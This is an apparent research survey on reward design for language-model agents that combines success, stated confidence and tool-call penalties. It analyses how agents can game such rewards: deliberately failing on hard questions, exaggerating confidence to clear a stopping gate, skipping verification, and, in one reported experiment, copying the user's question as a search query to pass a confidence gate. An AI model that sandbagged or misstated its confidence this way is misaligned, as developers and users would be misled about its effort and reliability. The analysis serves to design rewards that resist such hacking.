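In the column for k = 2, the average reward falls until p reaches 0.25 and then rises, but an agent still earns more by giving up whenever p is below one half. Tan and colleagues give the general turning point, (k − 1)/(2k), and call the scheme non-hackable above it, but their definition requires only that the reward rise with p over that range. An agent at p = 0.4 would gain by getting slightly better, but would gain more by giving up. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues use the threshold of one half.

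Under a proper scoring rule, an agent earns the most reward on each question by either doing its best or failing completely, never by partial sabotage. Suppose it writes nonsense half the time, which halves its chance p of being right, and honestly reports that lower chance. The graph of average reward against p curves upwards, so the highest point between 0 and the agent's real ability is always at one end.

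Across a dataset, this makes the hacking selective. With k = 2, an ideal agent answers the easier questions normally and deliberately fails those on which it has less than an even chance. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer might miss this if overall accuracy rises during training. The hacking has another drawback that a formula with a fixed p leaves out, because the agent might be able to learn to answer a question on which it has a 20% chance today. Damani and colleagues make this point about rewards for abstaining, since a model that stops attempting hard questions also stops learning from them.

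### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score has the same fault as the Brier score. With reported confidence q, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Honest reports still maximize the expected reward, but an honest attempt beats deliberate failure only when the chance of being right, p, is above about 0.648. An agent with a 60% chance of being right would therefore earn more on average by failing on purpose.

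Giving success more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Damani and colleagues prove that trying is always worthwhile if, at every stated confidence q, the bonus for success is at least the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough for every q.

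In practice, a developer can stop q from getting that close to zero. In Tan and colleagues' set-up, the lowest confidence an agent can state counts as 1/202. If the logarithmic part has a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every confidence the agent can state, so the agent has no incentive to fail on purpose.

### The general result

Tan and colleagues ask which pairs f and g are safe in general. Unlike Damani and colleagues, they let the bonus for being right vary with q. They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

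- **Interpretability:** f(q) rises with q and g(q) falls, so confidence helps when the agent is right and hurts when it is wrong.
- **Proper scoring:** for every p, the average reward is highest at q = p.
- **Best effort:** with honest reports, the average reward p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p) rises with p.

In a weaker version of the definition, ties are allowed. Their theorem covers smooth f and g, and states that a scheme is non-hackable in this weak sense exactly when there is a function h such that

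f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q = h(q) ≤ 0 for all q between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g, and f(0) and g(0) are the values they approach as q goes to zero. If h is strictly negative everywhere, the scheme is non-hackable in the strict sense.

The equation fixes the ratio between what a small increase in stated confidence adds to the reward for a right answer and what it takes from the reward for a wrong one. At q = 0.8, an increase that adds 0.01 to the first must take 0.04 from the second, because an honest agent at 0.8 is right four times as often as it is wrong. The increase then leaves the average reward unchanged for an agent whose true chance of being right is 0.8, raises it for an agent with a higher chance, and lowers it for an agent with a lower one. In general, the average reward changes with q at the rate (p − q)h(q), which is positive when q is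 below p and negative when q is above it.

The inequality f(0) ≥ g(0) takes care of effort. With honest reports, the average reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the amount by which a right answer beats a wrong one at the same confidence. This difference is smallest at zero confidence. So a developer who has already checked that a scheme is proper needs only one more comparison: does a right answer with no confidence earn at least as much as a wrong answer with no confidence? For the weighted Brier reward the two amounts are 1 − k and 0, and the scheme passes when k is at most 1. (Interpretability needs no separate check, since Tan and colleagues show that every proper scheme has it.)

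The success-only reward passes in the weak sense, with h = 0, because the agent earns the same reward whatever confidence it reports.

### From overconfident to underconfident

Reward schemes that all make honesty optimal can still penalise misstated confidence differently. Under RLCR, an agent that overstates or understates its chance of being right by 0.2 lowers its expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues compare this with the Brier-log hybrid, which gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the agent's stated confidence. If the agent's true chance is 0.7, saying 0.9 lowers its expected reward by 0.130, while saying 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Under the hybrid, an agent unsure of its chance should therefore lean towards the lower number.

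The size of the function h at a given confidence q measures how strongly the scheme corrects errors near q. For RLCR it is 2 everywhere. For the hybrid it is 1/(1 − q), which grows as q approaches 1, so overstating confidence reduces the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount. The reverse is true if the size of h shrinks as q rises.

Tan and colleagues order such schemes from the overconfident end: the success-only reward, a family that penalizes understated confidence more than overstated confidence, RLCR, a family that penalizes overstated confidence more, and the hybrid. They put the success-only reward first because the first family approaches it as that family's parameter grows. The success-only reward itself favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, since it penalizes neither.

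They suggest that a biased scheme may be useful when a model lacks the capacity to be both accurate and well calibrated. The choice of scheme could also depend on how people use the agent. If a confident error would lead people to deploy a faulty program without review, a scheme that favors underconfidence fits better, although its bias has no effect on an agent that knows p exactly.

### Paying the agent to abstain

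A different tradition lets the agent decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame models' false statements on the incentive to guess under success-only scoring, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) do again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their remedy is to announce a threshold t and score accordingly. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering then earns, on average,

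p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule reduces to success-only scoring.

The size of the penalty matters less than where the reward for abstaining falls between the rewards for a wrong answer and a right one. If a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets 1, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining also sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half.

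A hackable confidence reward can be read as an abstention rule that the developer may not have intended. With k = 1/(1 − t), the weighted Brier reward gives an honest attempt an average of p(p − t)/(1 − t). This is p times the value under the rule of Kalai and colleagues, so both change sign at p = t. A developer who wants an agent to abstain below 50% confidence could deliberately choose k = 2, provided the agent can abstain openly instead of having to submit a wrong answer.

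Tan and colleagues propose another way to set a threshold, by subtracting constants from f and g so that the average reward is lowest at p = t. The agent would abstain even when p is well above t, although they describe t as the point below which abstaining is better. If RLCR is modified this way with t = 0.3, an honest attempt earns (p − 0.3)² on average. A deliberate failure with q = 0 earns 0.09, so an honest attempt earns more only when p exceeds 0.6.

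### Averaging over thresholds

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that a threshold rule treats all answers on the same side of the threshold alike. With t = 0.75, an agent that is 76% confident and one that is 99% confident both answer. A single threshold also has to suit every user, though a student checking a date can tolerate more errors than a doctor checking a dose.

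Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by averaging over all thresholds. The agent states q once. For each t, the scoring program treats the agent as having answered if q is at least t and as having abstained otherwise. To keep rewards within bounds, Wu and colleagues rescale the rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the decision at t unchanged. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the averages are

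right answer: q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

In each line, the first part comes from the thresholds at which the agent answers, and the bracket comes from those at which it abstains. The result is the RLCR reward. Training an agent with RLCR therefore amounts to training it for users whose tolerances for error are spread evenly across all possible values.

Other mixtures of thresholds give other rewards. With the original penalty of t/(1 − t) and equally likely thresholds, the average is the Brier-log hybrid, which is harsher on overconfidence because the penalty for an error grows without limit as t approaches 1. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable scheme is a weighted average of abstention rules, plus a fixed amount for right answers and a fixed amount for wrong ones, where the amount for right answers is at least as large. Choosing among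 safe confidence rewards therefore means deciding which tolerances for error matter most and how much to reward correct answers regardless of confidence.

### The margin-separated reward

RLCR passes the test f(0) ≥ g(0) with nothing to spare, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when q = 0. Xuan and colleagues regard this overlap as a loophole for safe failure and propose a reward that closes it, the margin-separated calibration reward, or MSCR:

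right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive. Whatever confidence q the agent states, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. This gap of at least 1 always gives the agent an incentive to put effort into answering correctly.

Honesty is another matter. The average reward is p + β₁p(2q − q²) − β₂(1 − p)q². It stops rising with q where β₁p(1 − q) = β₂(1 − p)q, so the best report is

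q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

This equals p only if the weights are equal, apart from the trivial cases p = 0 and p = 1. Otherwise the agent should multiply its true odds of being right by β₁/β₂.

| True chance, p | Best report, β₁ = 2β₂ | Best report, β₁ = β₂ | Best report, β₂ = 2β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Xuan and colleagues require only that both weights be positive, which allows all three columns. Despite the distortion, the agent still reports higher confidence when its true chance of being correct is higher, so its confidence ranks its answers correctly. A developer who knows the two weights could undo the distortion with a formula, but a user who takes the stated number at face value would be misled.

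With equal weights β, MSCR simplifies to

(1 + β)S − β(q − S)²

With equal weights, MSCR is 1 + β times the weighted Brier reward with k = β/(1 + β), so choosing β amounts to choosing a k below 1. For β = 1/2, it is 1.5 times the reward with k = 1/3, which Xuan and colleagues test as a separate design. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group, so this factor cancels unless the reward also includes a fixed penalty for bad formatting. Both designs have a margin, so if MSCR trains better agents than k = 1/3 does, the cause must be a different β, unequal weights or chance.

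### What is optimal and what training finds

All these results assume an agent that knows p and chooses the best report and level of effort. A model in training may never learn to do this.

In these proofs, p is really the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right. If a grading program wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, an agent that is certain of its answers earns the most reward by reporting a confidence of 0.9.

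Training can also get stuck with a reward that is safe in theory, such as RLCR's. A right answer with confidence q earns 2q more than a wrong answer with the same confidence, so an agent that has drifted down to q = 0.05 gains only 0.10 by being right. If it becomes careless as a result, its low confidence becomes accurate, and the incentive to recover gets even weaker. At q = 0 there is no incentive left, and GRPO's division by the spread of rewards cannot restore one, because right and wrong answers earn the same. An honest attempt would still earn p² on average, but the agent would have to raise its confidence and its accuracy together to get that reward. With k = 1/3, by contrast, a right answer at q = 0 earns 2/3 more than a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues saw accuracy fall in search agents trained with the RLCR reward.

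A model also may not exploit a reward that is hackable in theory. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with the hackable logarithmic reward and found no sign that it failed deliberately.

Wu and colleagues got a similar result with the abstention rule. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, included the threshold t in each prompt, drew t at random and applied the matching penalty, so the best policy was to answer whenever p exceeded t. After training, the model refused at nearly the same rate whatever t was, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

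## Theory: what changes when all three terms are added together

With the RLCR reward and no price on calls, an agent that honestly reports its chance of success, p, earns p² on average. Charging μ for each of its n calls lowers that to

p² − μn

The price doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honest reporting is still best. But the confidence term changes which calls are worth making. A call that raises the chance of success from p to p′ now pays only if p′² − p² exceeds μ, or equivalently if

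(p′ − p)(p′ + p) > μ

With a success-only reward, a tool call is worth making if p′ − p > μ, where p and p′ are the chances of success before and after the call and μ is the penalty for making it. The confidence term multiplies the gain p′ − p by p′ + p. The agent therefore has less reason to search on hard tasks, where p′ + p is below 1, and more reason on easy ones, where it is above 1.

This is a derivation, not an experimental finding, and it again assumes an agent that knows p.

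### Guess, search or verify

Suppose each call reduces the reward by 0.06 and the agent has three policies. It can guess from memory (no calls), search (two calls), or search and then verify (four calls). The table gives the average reward for an honest agent, with the best policy for each task in bold. The last column uses MSCR, the margin-separated reward of Xuan and colleagues, with both weights at 0.5, so an honest attempt has an average reward of p + 0.5p² − μn.

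| Task | Policy | Calls | Chance of success | Success-only, minus price | RLCR, minus price | MSCR, minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Guess | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Easy | Search | 2 | 0.70 | **0.58** | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Easy | Search and verify | 4 | 0.80 | 0.56 | **0.40** | **0.88** |
| Hard | Guess | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.00** | 0.05 |
| Hard | Search | 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
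| Hard | Search and verify | 4 | 0.35 | **0.11** | −0.12 | **0.17** |

On the easy task, the two verification calls carry a penalty of 0.12. They raise the expected reward by 0.10 under the success-only reward, so they aren't worth making, and by 0.15 under RLCR, so they are. On the hard task, the confidence term discourages verification instead. Verifying the answer rather than guessing adds 0.30 under the success-only reward, which exceeds the 0.24 penalty for the four calls, but only 0.12 under RLCR. Under RLCR, the agent therefore does best to guess and honestly report a confidence of 5%.

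When the agent stops verifying and starts guessing on the hard task, its success rate falls from 35% to 5%, but its average Brier score improves from 0.23 to 0.05. A developer who watched only the Brier score might think the agent had improved. To keep the agent verifying on this task, the developer would have to set the penalty below 0.03 per tool call, compared with 0.075 under the success-only reward.

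Under MSCR, verification is best on both tasks. Before the penalty, a call raises the expected reward by (p′ − p)(1 + 0.5(p′ + p)), which is always more than under the success-only reward. Part of that advantage is only a matter of scale, because with these weights MSCR is 1.5 times the weighted Brier reward with k = 1/3. A call penalty of 0.06 under MSCR therefore has the same effect as 0.04 under the Brier reward, and switching between the two without adjusting μ changes the effective penalty. If the penalty stays at 0.06, the k = 1/3 reward makes search narrowly better than verification on the easy task (0.510 against 0.507), and guessing and verifying tie on the hard one.

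When a call raises an honest agent's success rate from p to p′, a Brier term with weight k multiplies the gain from the call by 1 + k(p′ + p − 1). This factor stays between 2/3 and 4/3 at k = 1/3, and ranges from 0 to 2 at k = 1. At k = 2 it is negative whenever p′ + p is below one half, so the agent would lose reward by making even a free call that raised its success rate from 5% to 35%.

Other proper scoring rules also reward the same gain in the chance of success more when that chance is already high. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, f(q) and g(q) are the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence q. A call that raises the chance of success from p to p′ adds the area under f(q) − g(q) between p and p′ to the expected reward, and f(q) − g(q) grows as q rises. Going from 5% to 35% adds 0.07 under the Brier-log hybrid, compared with 0.12 under RLCR.

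### Calls that show whether the answer is right

The table assumes that every attempt under a given policy has the same chance of success. A real check usually separates good attempts from bad ones, and the agent can then state high confidence in some and low confidence in others. Before the price, its average reward under RLCR is the average of p′² over these cases, which exceeds the square of the average by the variance. If p̄ is the average chance of success after the call, the call pays when

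(p̄ − p)(p̄ + p) + variance of p′ > μ

A tool call can be worthwhile even if it never changes the answer. Suppose a coding agent has written a fix that is 50% likely to work. It can run a test that shows whether the fix works, but it can't repair the fix if the test fails. Under a success-only reward, the test adds nothing. Under RLCR, the agent earns 0.25 on average without the test. With the test, it earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, or 0.5 on average. The gain of 0.25 would offset the penalty for four calls at 0.06 each. A call penalty alone encourages an agent to skip checks, and the confidence term works against that.

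The same effect can reverse the result for the hard task. Suppose that after searching and verifying, the agent is 95% likely to be right in a third of its attempts and 5% likely in the rest. It still succeeds 35% of the time, but its average reward after the tool-call penalty is now 0.06 instead of −0.12, well above the 0.0025 for guessing. Combining RLCR with a tool-call penalty discourages work on hard tasks mainly when the agent can't tell which of its attempts succeeded.

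Search agents are probably more exposed to this than coding agents because, as Xuan and colleagues argue, search results show errors less clearly than a program's output does.

### While the agent is still learning

During training, an agent's stated confidence may be far from its chance of success. If it states the same confidence q on every task, its average reward under RLCR with a penalty μ per call is 2qp − q² − μn, where p is its probability of success and n is the number of calls. This reward multiplies each call's contribution to success by 2q on every task. For an agent that always states 0.9, the multiplier is 1.8, compared with 1 under a success-only reward. On the hard task, its average reward is −0.72 if it guesses, −0.57 if it searches and −0.42 if it verifies, so verifying is best.

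Once the agent has learned to state low confidence on hard tasks, guessing on them earns the most reward. Tool use on those tasks could therefore stay high early in training, then fall as calibration improves. How soon it falls depends on the confidence values the agent tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, the model learns only from values it produces in its own attempts. A model that never outputs 5% gets no direct evidence that 5% would have earned more reward.

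Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in a group, even a tiny penalty per call can have a large effect when every attempt succeeds. Differences in stated confidence reduce this effect. If four successful attempts state confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the Brier penalties alone give their rewards a standard deviation of 0.033. At μ = 0.001, an extra call then lowers the advantage by about 0.03, compared with 0.89 in the earlier group of four successes with one to four calls. As the agent learns to state the same high confidence in every success, the standard deviation shrinks and the effect of the call penalty grows again.

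Training on confidence may also change how much a model writes, even without a length penalty. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, fine-tuned four reasoning models to predict their own confidence at points partway through a problem. The training target was the model's own probability for a trial answer at that point, and nothing in the training rewarded brevity. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens, with no significant change in accuracy. Randomly shuffling the confidence labels shrank or eliminated this reduction.

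That result concerns reasoning tokens and supervised training, so it may not carry over to tool calls. If it does, training with all three terms would cut more calls than the per-call penalty would alone, and a developer who set μ from the stopping rule would cut more calls than intended.

### When one term depends on another

So far the tool-call penalty and the confidence term have been separate deductions. Linking them gives the agent a reason to misstate its confidence. This would happen, for instance, if developers let a confident agent stop early or reduced the penalty per call for an unsure one.

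A flat bonus for stated confidence has the mildest effect. Under S + bq − μn, the agent claims certainty, just as it would without a penalty on calls, and earns p + b − μn. Its stated confidence carries no information, but the best number of calls doesn't change because every policy earns the same bonus b. If only right answers earn the bonus, with b = 1, the agent earns 2p − μn. This doubles the value of success, which changes the best number of calls just as halving the penalty per call would.

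*ConfClip* (2025) uses a related bonus, without a penalty for tool calls. It multiplies the correctness reward by the probability the model assigned to its own response, adjusted for length. This probability is harder to fake than a stated confidence, since raising it requires the model to become more likely to write that response. But the bonus pushes the model towards certainty in a similar way, because a correct answer gets a larger reward when the model is surer of it.

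Suppose the agent, trained with the RLCR reward, may stop only when it states a confidence of at least 0.8. Its chance of success is p = 0.7, and it would need three more calls to raise that to 0.8. Making the calls gives an expected reward of 0.64 − 0.18 = 0.46, where 0.18 is the penalty for the calls. Claiming 0.8 without making them gives 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48, because the Brier penalty for such a small exaggeration is only 0.01. A bonus b for stating a confidence of at least τ also encourages exaggeration. Overstating confidence as τ lowers the expected reward by (τ − p)², so an agent below the threshold gains by doing so whenever τ − p is less than √b. With τ = 0.8 and b = 0.04, any agent whose chance of success is between 60% and 80% gains by claiming 80%.

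A discount for low confidence has the opposite effect. A developer might charge μq per call instead of μ, reasoning that an unsure agent ought to search more. The best report is then p − μn/2, as long as this is positive. After four calls at μ = 0.06, an agent with an 80% chance of being right should report 68%. The agent understates its confidence more as it gathers more evidence.

### Published designs

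Few studies train success, stated confidence and the cost of tool calls together; most work addresses either efficiency or calibration. In their survey, Yang and colleagues define an efficient agent by its success and resource use, without mentioning confidence. The rewards that Xuan and colleagues propose score confidence but do not penalize tool calls. MASH, which they use as a baseline, penalizes excessive searching and produces abstention as a by-product.

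LA-CDM is the closest to a three-term design. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. One language model plays two roles. As the hypothesis agent, it outputs the most likely diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 10. As the decision agent, it uses that output to choose between ordering another medical test and giving a final diagnosis. Training rotates among three objectives: supervised learning of the correct diagnosis, a logarithmic score for the confidence, and a reward for the final diagnosis minus the cost of the tests. The researchers found rotation much more stable than training on all three at once.

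Because the decision agent's reward contains no confidence score, a test increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis enough to outweigh its cost, and this benefit isn't discounted further in hard cases. The logarithmic score alone would favour a deliberately wrong diagnosis with zero confidence, but the supervised objective counteracts that. On records of patients with four abdominal conditions, adding the cost term reduced the average cost of tests from $1,428 to $1,296 per patient and mean accuracy from 82.3% to 81.3%. The comparisons remove either the cost term or the whole hypothesis agent, so they don't isolate how the confidence reward interacts with the cost term.

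*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) uses no explicit confidence term. Copies of one model are trained to answer questions as a group. An asker without tools consults two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search medical abstracts, and each helper marks its reply as an answer or a hedge. The group's reward is a score for the final answer minus a small penalty δ per search. Hedging helps only because the asker tends to pick the more confident reply, so a helper that marks a guess as an answer can lower the whole group's score.

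Their analysis of a simplified game shows when the helper with the better tool, and only that helper, will search. First, the better tool must beat guessing by more than δ, or neither helper searches. Second, the other tool must either fail to beat guessing by δ or be worse than the better tool by more than 2δ. If only the first condition holds, one helper still searches, but it could be either one. The game leaves out bluffing, since a helper can only search and answer confidently or guess and hedge. But the shared reward also discourages bluffing, because if the asker chose at random between a searched answer and a bluff, the group's chance of success would fall to the average of the two answers' chances of being correct.

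An experiment supports this account. When the asker could see which helper had which tool, it no longer needed the hedges, and the trained model's choice between answering and hedging predicted whether it was right much less well. The model trained without that information was also tested alone with Wikipedia search. On a set of questions about obscure facts, its search rate fell from 0.995 before training to 0.48 after, while its score fell only from 0.338 to 0.321. On a similar question set it had not trained on, the reduction in searches was larger, but its score dropped from 0.521 to 0.434.

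*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the agent confidence as an input instead of rewarding it. The reward for success is multiplied by a factor γ, less than 1, for each retrieval, and a failure earns 0. Retrieving is therefore worthwhile if γ times the chance of success afterwards is at least the chance without it. Because the decision depends on the ratio of the two chances, this rule favours calls on hard tasks, while RLCR has the opposite effect. With γ = 0.94 per call, verification would be best on both tasks in the table, narrowly on the easy one and with an expected reward of 0.27 against 0.05 for guessing on the hard one.

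For factual questions, the researchers asked the model for its confidence, corrected the number with a regression fitted to held-out data, and put the result in the prompt. The correction reduced calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, and the agent earned an average reward of 0.293 with the corrected number, against 0.283 without it. The agent had no incentive to misreport its confidence, because the researchers didn't train it on this task. They trained agents on a second task, reading data files of unknown format, where the relative penalties for testing the format and running code varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always tested first, whatever the penalties. Giving the agent estimated probabilities for each format made its choices respond to the penalties and raised the average reward from 0.259 to 0.268. So an agent may not learn to respond to the penalties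 even when the reward makes doing so optimal.

β-GRPO, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, makes confidence a gate. A right answer earns 1 only if every token in the agent's search queries had a probability above a threshold, which they set at 0.4. An agent that doesn't search needs only to be right. There is no price on calls, but the gate gives the agent two ways to game it: write predictable queries, or skip the search. In an example they print, the trained agent's query repeats the user's question word for word. Yet it didn't skip more of the searches it needed. The error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, and the share of unnecessary searches fell slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9%. Training with this reward from scratch failed to produce useful searching, so they started from an agent that already knew how to search.

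Several recent designs base the search penalty on whether the agent needed to search, rather than on its self-reported confidence. *SAAS* (2026) estimates this from attempts with search switched on and off. If a question needs no search, every search receives a fixed penalty; otherwise, only searches beyond the necessary minimum do, and failed attempts are not penalized. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the reward only when the agent searches on a question it can answer without help. *Search-G1* (2026) estimates from the model's internal representations whether it could answer unaided, and gives less credit for searching when it could. The first search carries no penalty, and repeated searching carries a fixed penalty when the answer is correct.

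Under these three designs, an agent can't reduce the penalty on its searches by claiming to be unsure. It could fail on purpose when search is off, so that *SAAS* classes the question as needing search, but it would lose the accuracy reward on those attempts.

*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) instead scores each search by how much the evidence raises the estimated reliability of the agent's conclusion. This corresponds to p′ − p, so a search that takes the agent from 5% to 35% counts as much as one that takes it from 65% to 95%. RLCR rewards the second search four times as much as the first, so adding RLCR to train stated confidence would bring back the bias against hard tasks.

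## Experiments: how many tool calls can be removed without losing success

In theory, a small enough penalty on tool calls removes only useless calls, while a large one removes useful calls too. To find out how many calls of each kind a real agent makes, researchers train an agent with a penalty and compare it with an agent that had no penalty. Most published comparisons use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are questions with short answers.

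### OTC-PO: success times a factor

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, assume that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of calls that leads to a right answer. Their method, OTC-PO, multiplies success by a factor that is 1 at that number and falls as the agent makes more calls:

R = S × factor

PPO samples only one attempt per question at each training step, so the version for PPO has nothing to compare an attempt with. Its factor is cos(πn/(2n + c)), where n is the number of calls made and c is the most the agent may make. The version for GRPO finds k, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far, and uses sin(πn/(n + k)). If k is zero, it uses the PPO formula. With c = 4, the factors are:

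| Calls made | PPO, or GRPO with k = 0 | GRPO with k = 1 | GRPO with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

(The dashes mark cases that can't occur, since no correct attempt uses fewer than k calls.)

These penalties are large. In the first column, a first call raises the average reward only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.15. Take the easy task from the theory section, where zero to four calls give success rates of 40%, 60%, 72%, 78% and 80%. The average rewards are 0.40, 0.52, 0.51, 0.46 and 0.40, so the agent does best with a single call, which succeeds 20 points less often than four calls. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward does not reduce accuracy, but their argument concludes that the best policy has an accuracy of 1, so it applies only to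 a model that can learn to answer everything correctly.

Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search tool, and the math versions of those models to solve competition problems with a code interpreter. The baselines are Search-R1 and ToRL, two existing methods that reward success without penalizing tool calls, both of which they re-ran. NQ, or Natural Questions, is a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. Each cell below gives the baseline result first and the OTC-PO result second.

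| Model and algorithm | Test | Accuracy (%) | Calls per question | Right answers per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | NQ | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 0.23 → 0.35 |
| 3B, PPO | HotpotQA | 27.9 → 26.0 | 1.72 → 1.03 | 0.16 → 0.25 |
| 3B, GRPO | NQ | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 0.28 → 0.44 |
| 3B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 31.2 → 36.5 | 1.80 → 1.39 | 0.17 → 0.26 |
| 7B, PPO | NQ | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 0.14 → 0.43 |
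| 7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0 → 38.3 | 3.74 → 1.46 | 0.10 → 0.26 |
| 7B, GRPO | NQ | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 0.24 → 0.45 |
| 7B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 34.1 → 36.6 | 2.11 → 1.01 | 0.16 → 0.36 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 23.3 → 20.0 | 2.2 → 1.1 | 0.11 → 0.18 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 23.3 → 20.0 | 2.3 → 1.1 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| 7B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7 → 36.7 | 2.1 → 0.7 | 0.18 → 0.52 |
| 7B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 26.7 → 23.3 | 2.1 → 0.8 | 0.13 → 0.29 |

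The headline result is that the 7B PPO agent made 68.3% fewer calls on NQ with almost no change in accuracy, although 6.5% of its answers became right and 6.9% became wrong. Across the table, accuracy fell in six rows, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The falls on AIME mean little, because each year's test has 30 problems and a drop of 3.3 points is a single problem. The 3B PPO agent's loss of accuracy on NQ is probably real, because the agent also scored lower than its baseline on four of five question sets it had not trained on, and tied on the fifth.

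### Why tool productivity can mislead

Tool productivity (last column) rose in every row, including the six where accuracy fell. For example, on 100 NQ questions, the 3B PPO agent went from about 40 right answers with 174 calls to about 36 with 101, which lowered its accuracy by 12% and raised its productivity by 51%.

Productivity, the ratio of right answers to tool calls, rises whenever calls fall by a larger share than right answers do. An agent that halves its calls can lose almost half its right answers and still have higher productivity. An agent that never calls a tool has infinite productivity if it answers even one question correctly.

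The number of calls saved for each right answer lost is a better guide. The 3B PPO agent saved about 15 on NQ, so the trade is worth making only if a call costs more than a fifteenth of what a right answer is worth (μ above roughly 0.07). The 1.5B agent saved about 33 calls for each right answer it lost on AIME 2024.

### What else could explain the results

Both GRPO search agents gained accuracy on both tests while searching less. Wang and colleagues credit better internal reasoning. But they also report that GRPO was less stable than PPO and that their method substantially delayed GRPO's breakdown in training, so the GRPO baselines may simply have broken down sooner.

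The prompt may also explain some of the reduction in tool calls. The search experiments used a rewritten version of Search-R1's instructions, which told the model to search only if it lacked some knowledge and to make every search count. The mathematics experiments kept their original prompt, and calls still fell by at least half, which is better evidence that the reward itself reduces tool calls.

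One side experiment gives an idea of how noisy these numbers are. Doubling the whole reward for the 7B PPO agent doesn't change which behaviour earns most, apart from weakening a separate penalty for drifting away from the original model. Yet accuracy on NQ fell from 44.6% to 35.4%, and calls rose from 1.04 to 1.57. Many of the differences in the table are smaller than these changes.

### What counts as one call too many

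The fewest calls in any correct attempt is an unreliable baseline, because one lucky guess can set it to zero. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 10% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after a search. In 22 attempts from memory, it has a 90% chance of being right at least once. After one such correct guess, the agent is penalized for every search on that question.

The minimum number of calls that OTC-PO uses as its standard can also be too high. If every correct attempt so far made three calls when one would have been enough, three calls earn the full reward. Fang and Sun (2026) raise this objection in *AdaTIR*, and argue that the biased minimum leaves redundant calls in place. Even so, *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools, uses a similar factor based on the fewest calls in each group.

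Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also keep a record of the fewest calls, but soften the charge for exceeding it. They grade answers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer, and count 0.8 or more as correct. The reward for a correct answer is

R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × e^(−0.75(n − k))

An answer below the threshold earns only the first term. A perfect answer earns 1.00 at the record, then 0.74, 0.61 and 0.55 with one, two and three extra calls, and never less than 0.5. The first extra call therefore costs more than the next two together. (Cursor also chose a nonlinear penalty for Composer 2.)

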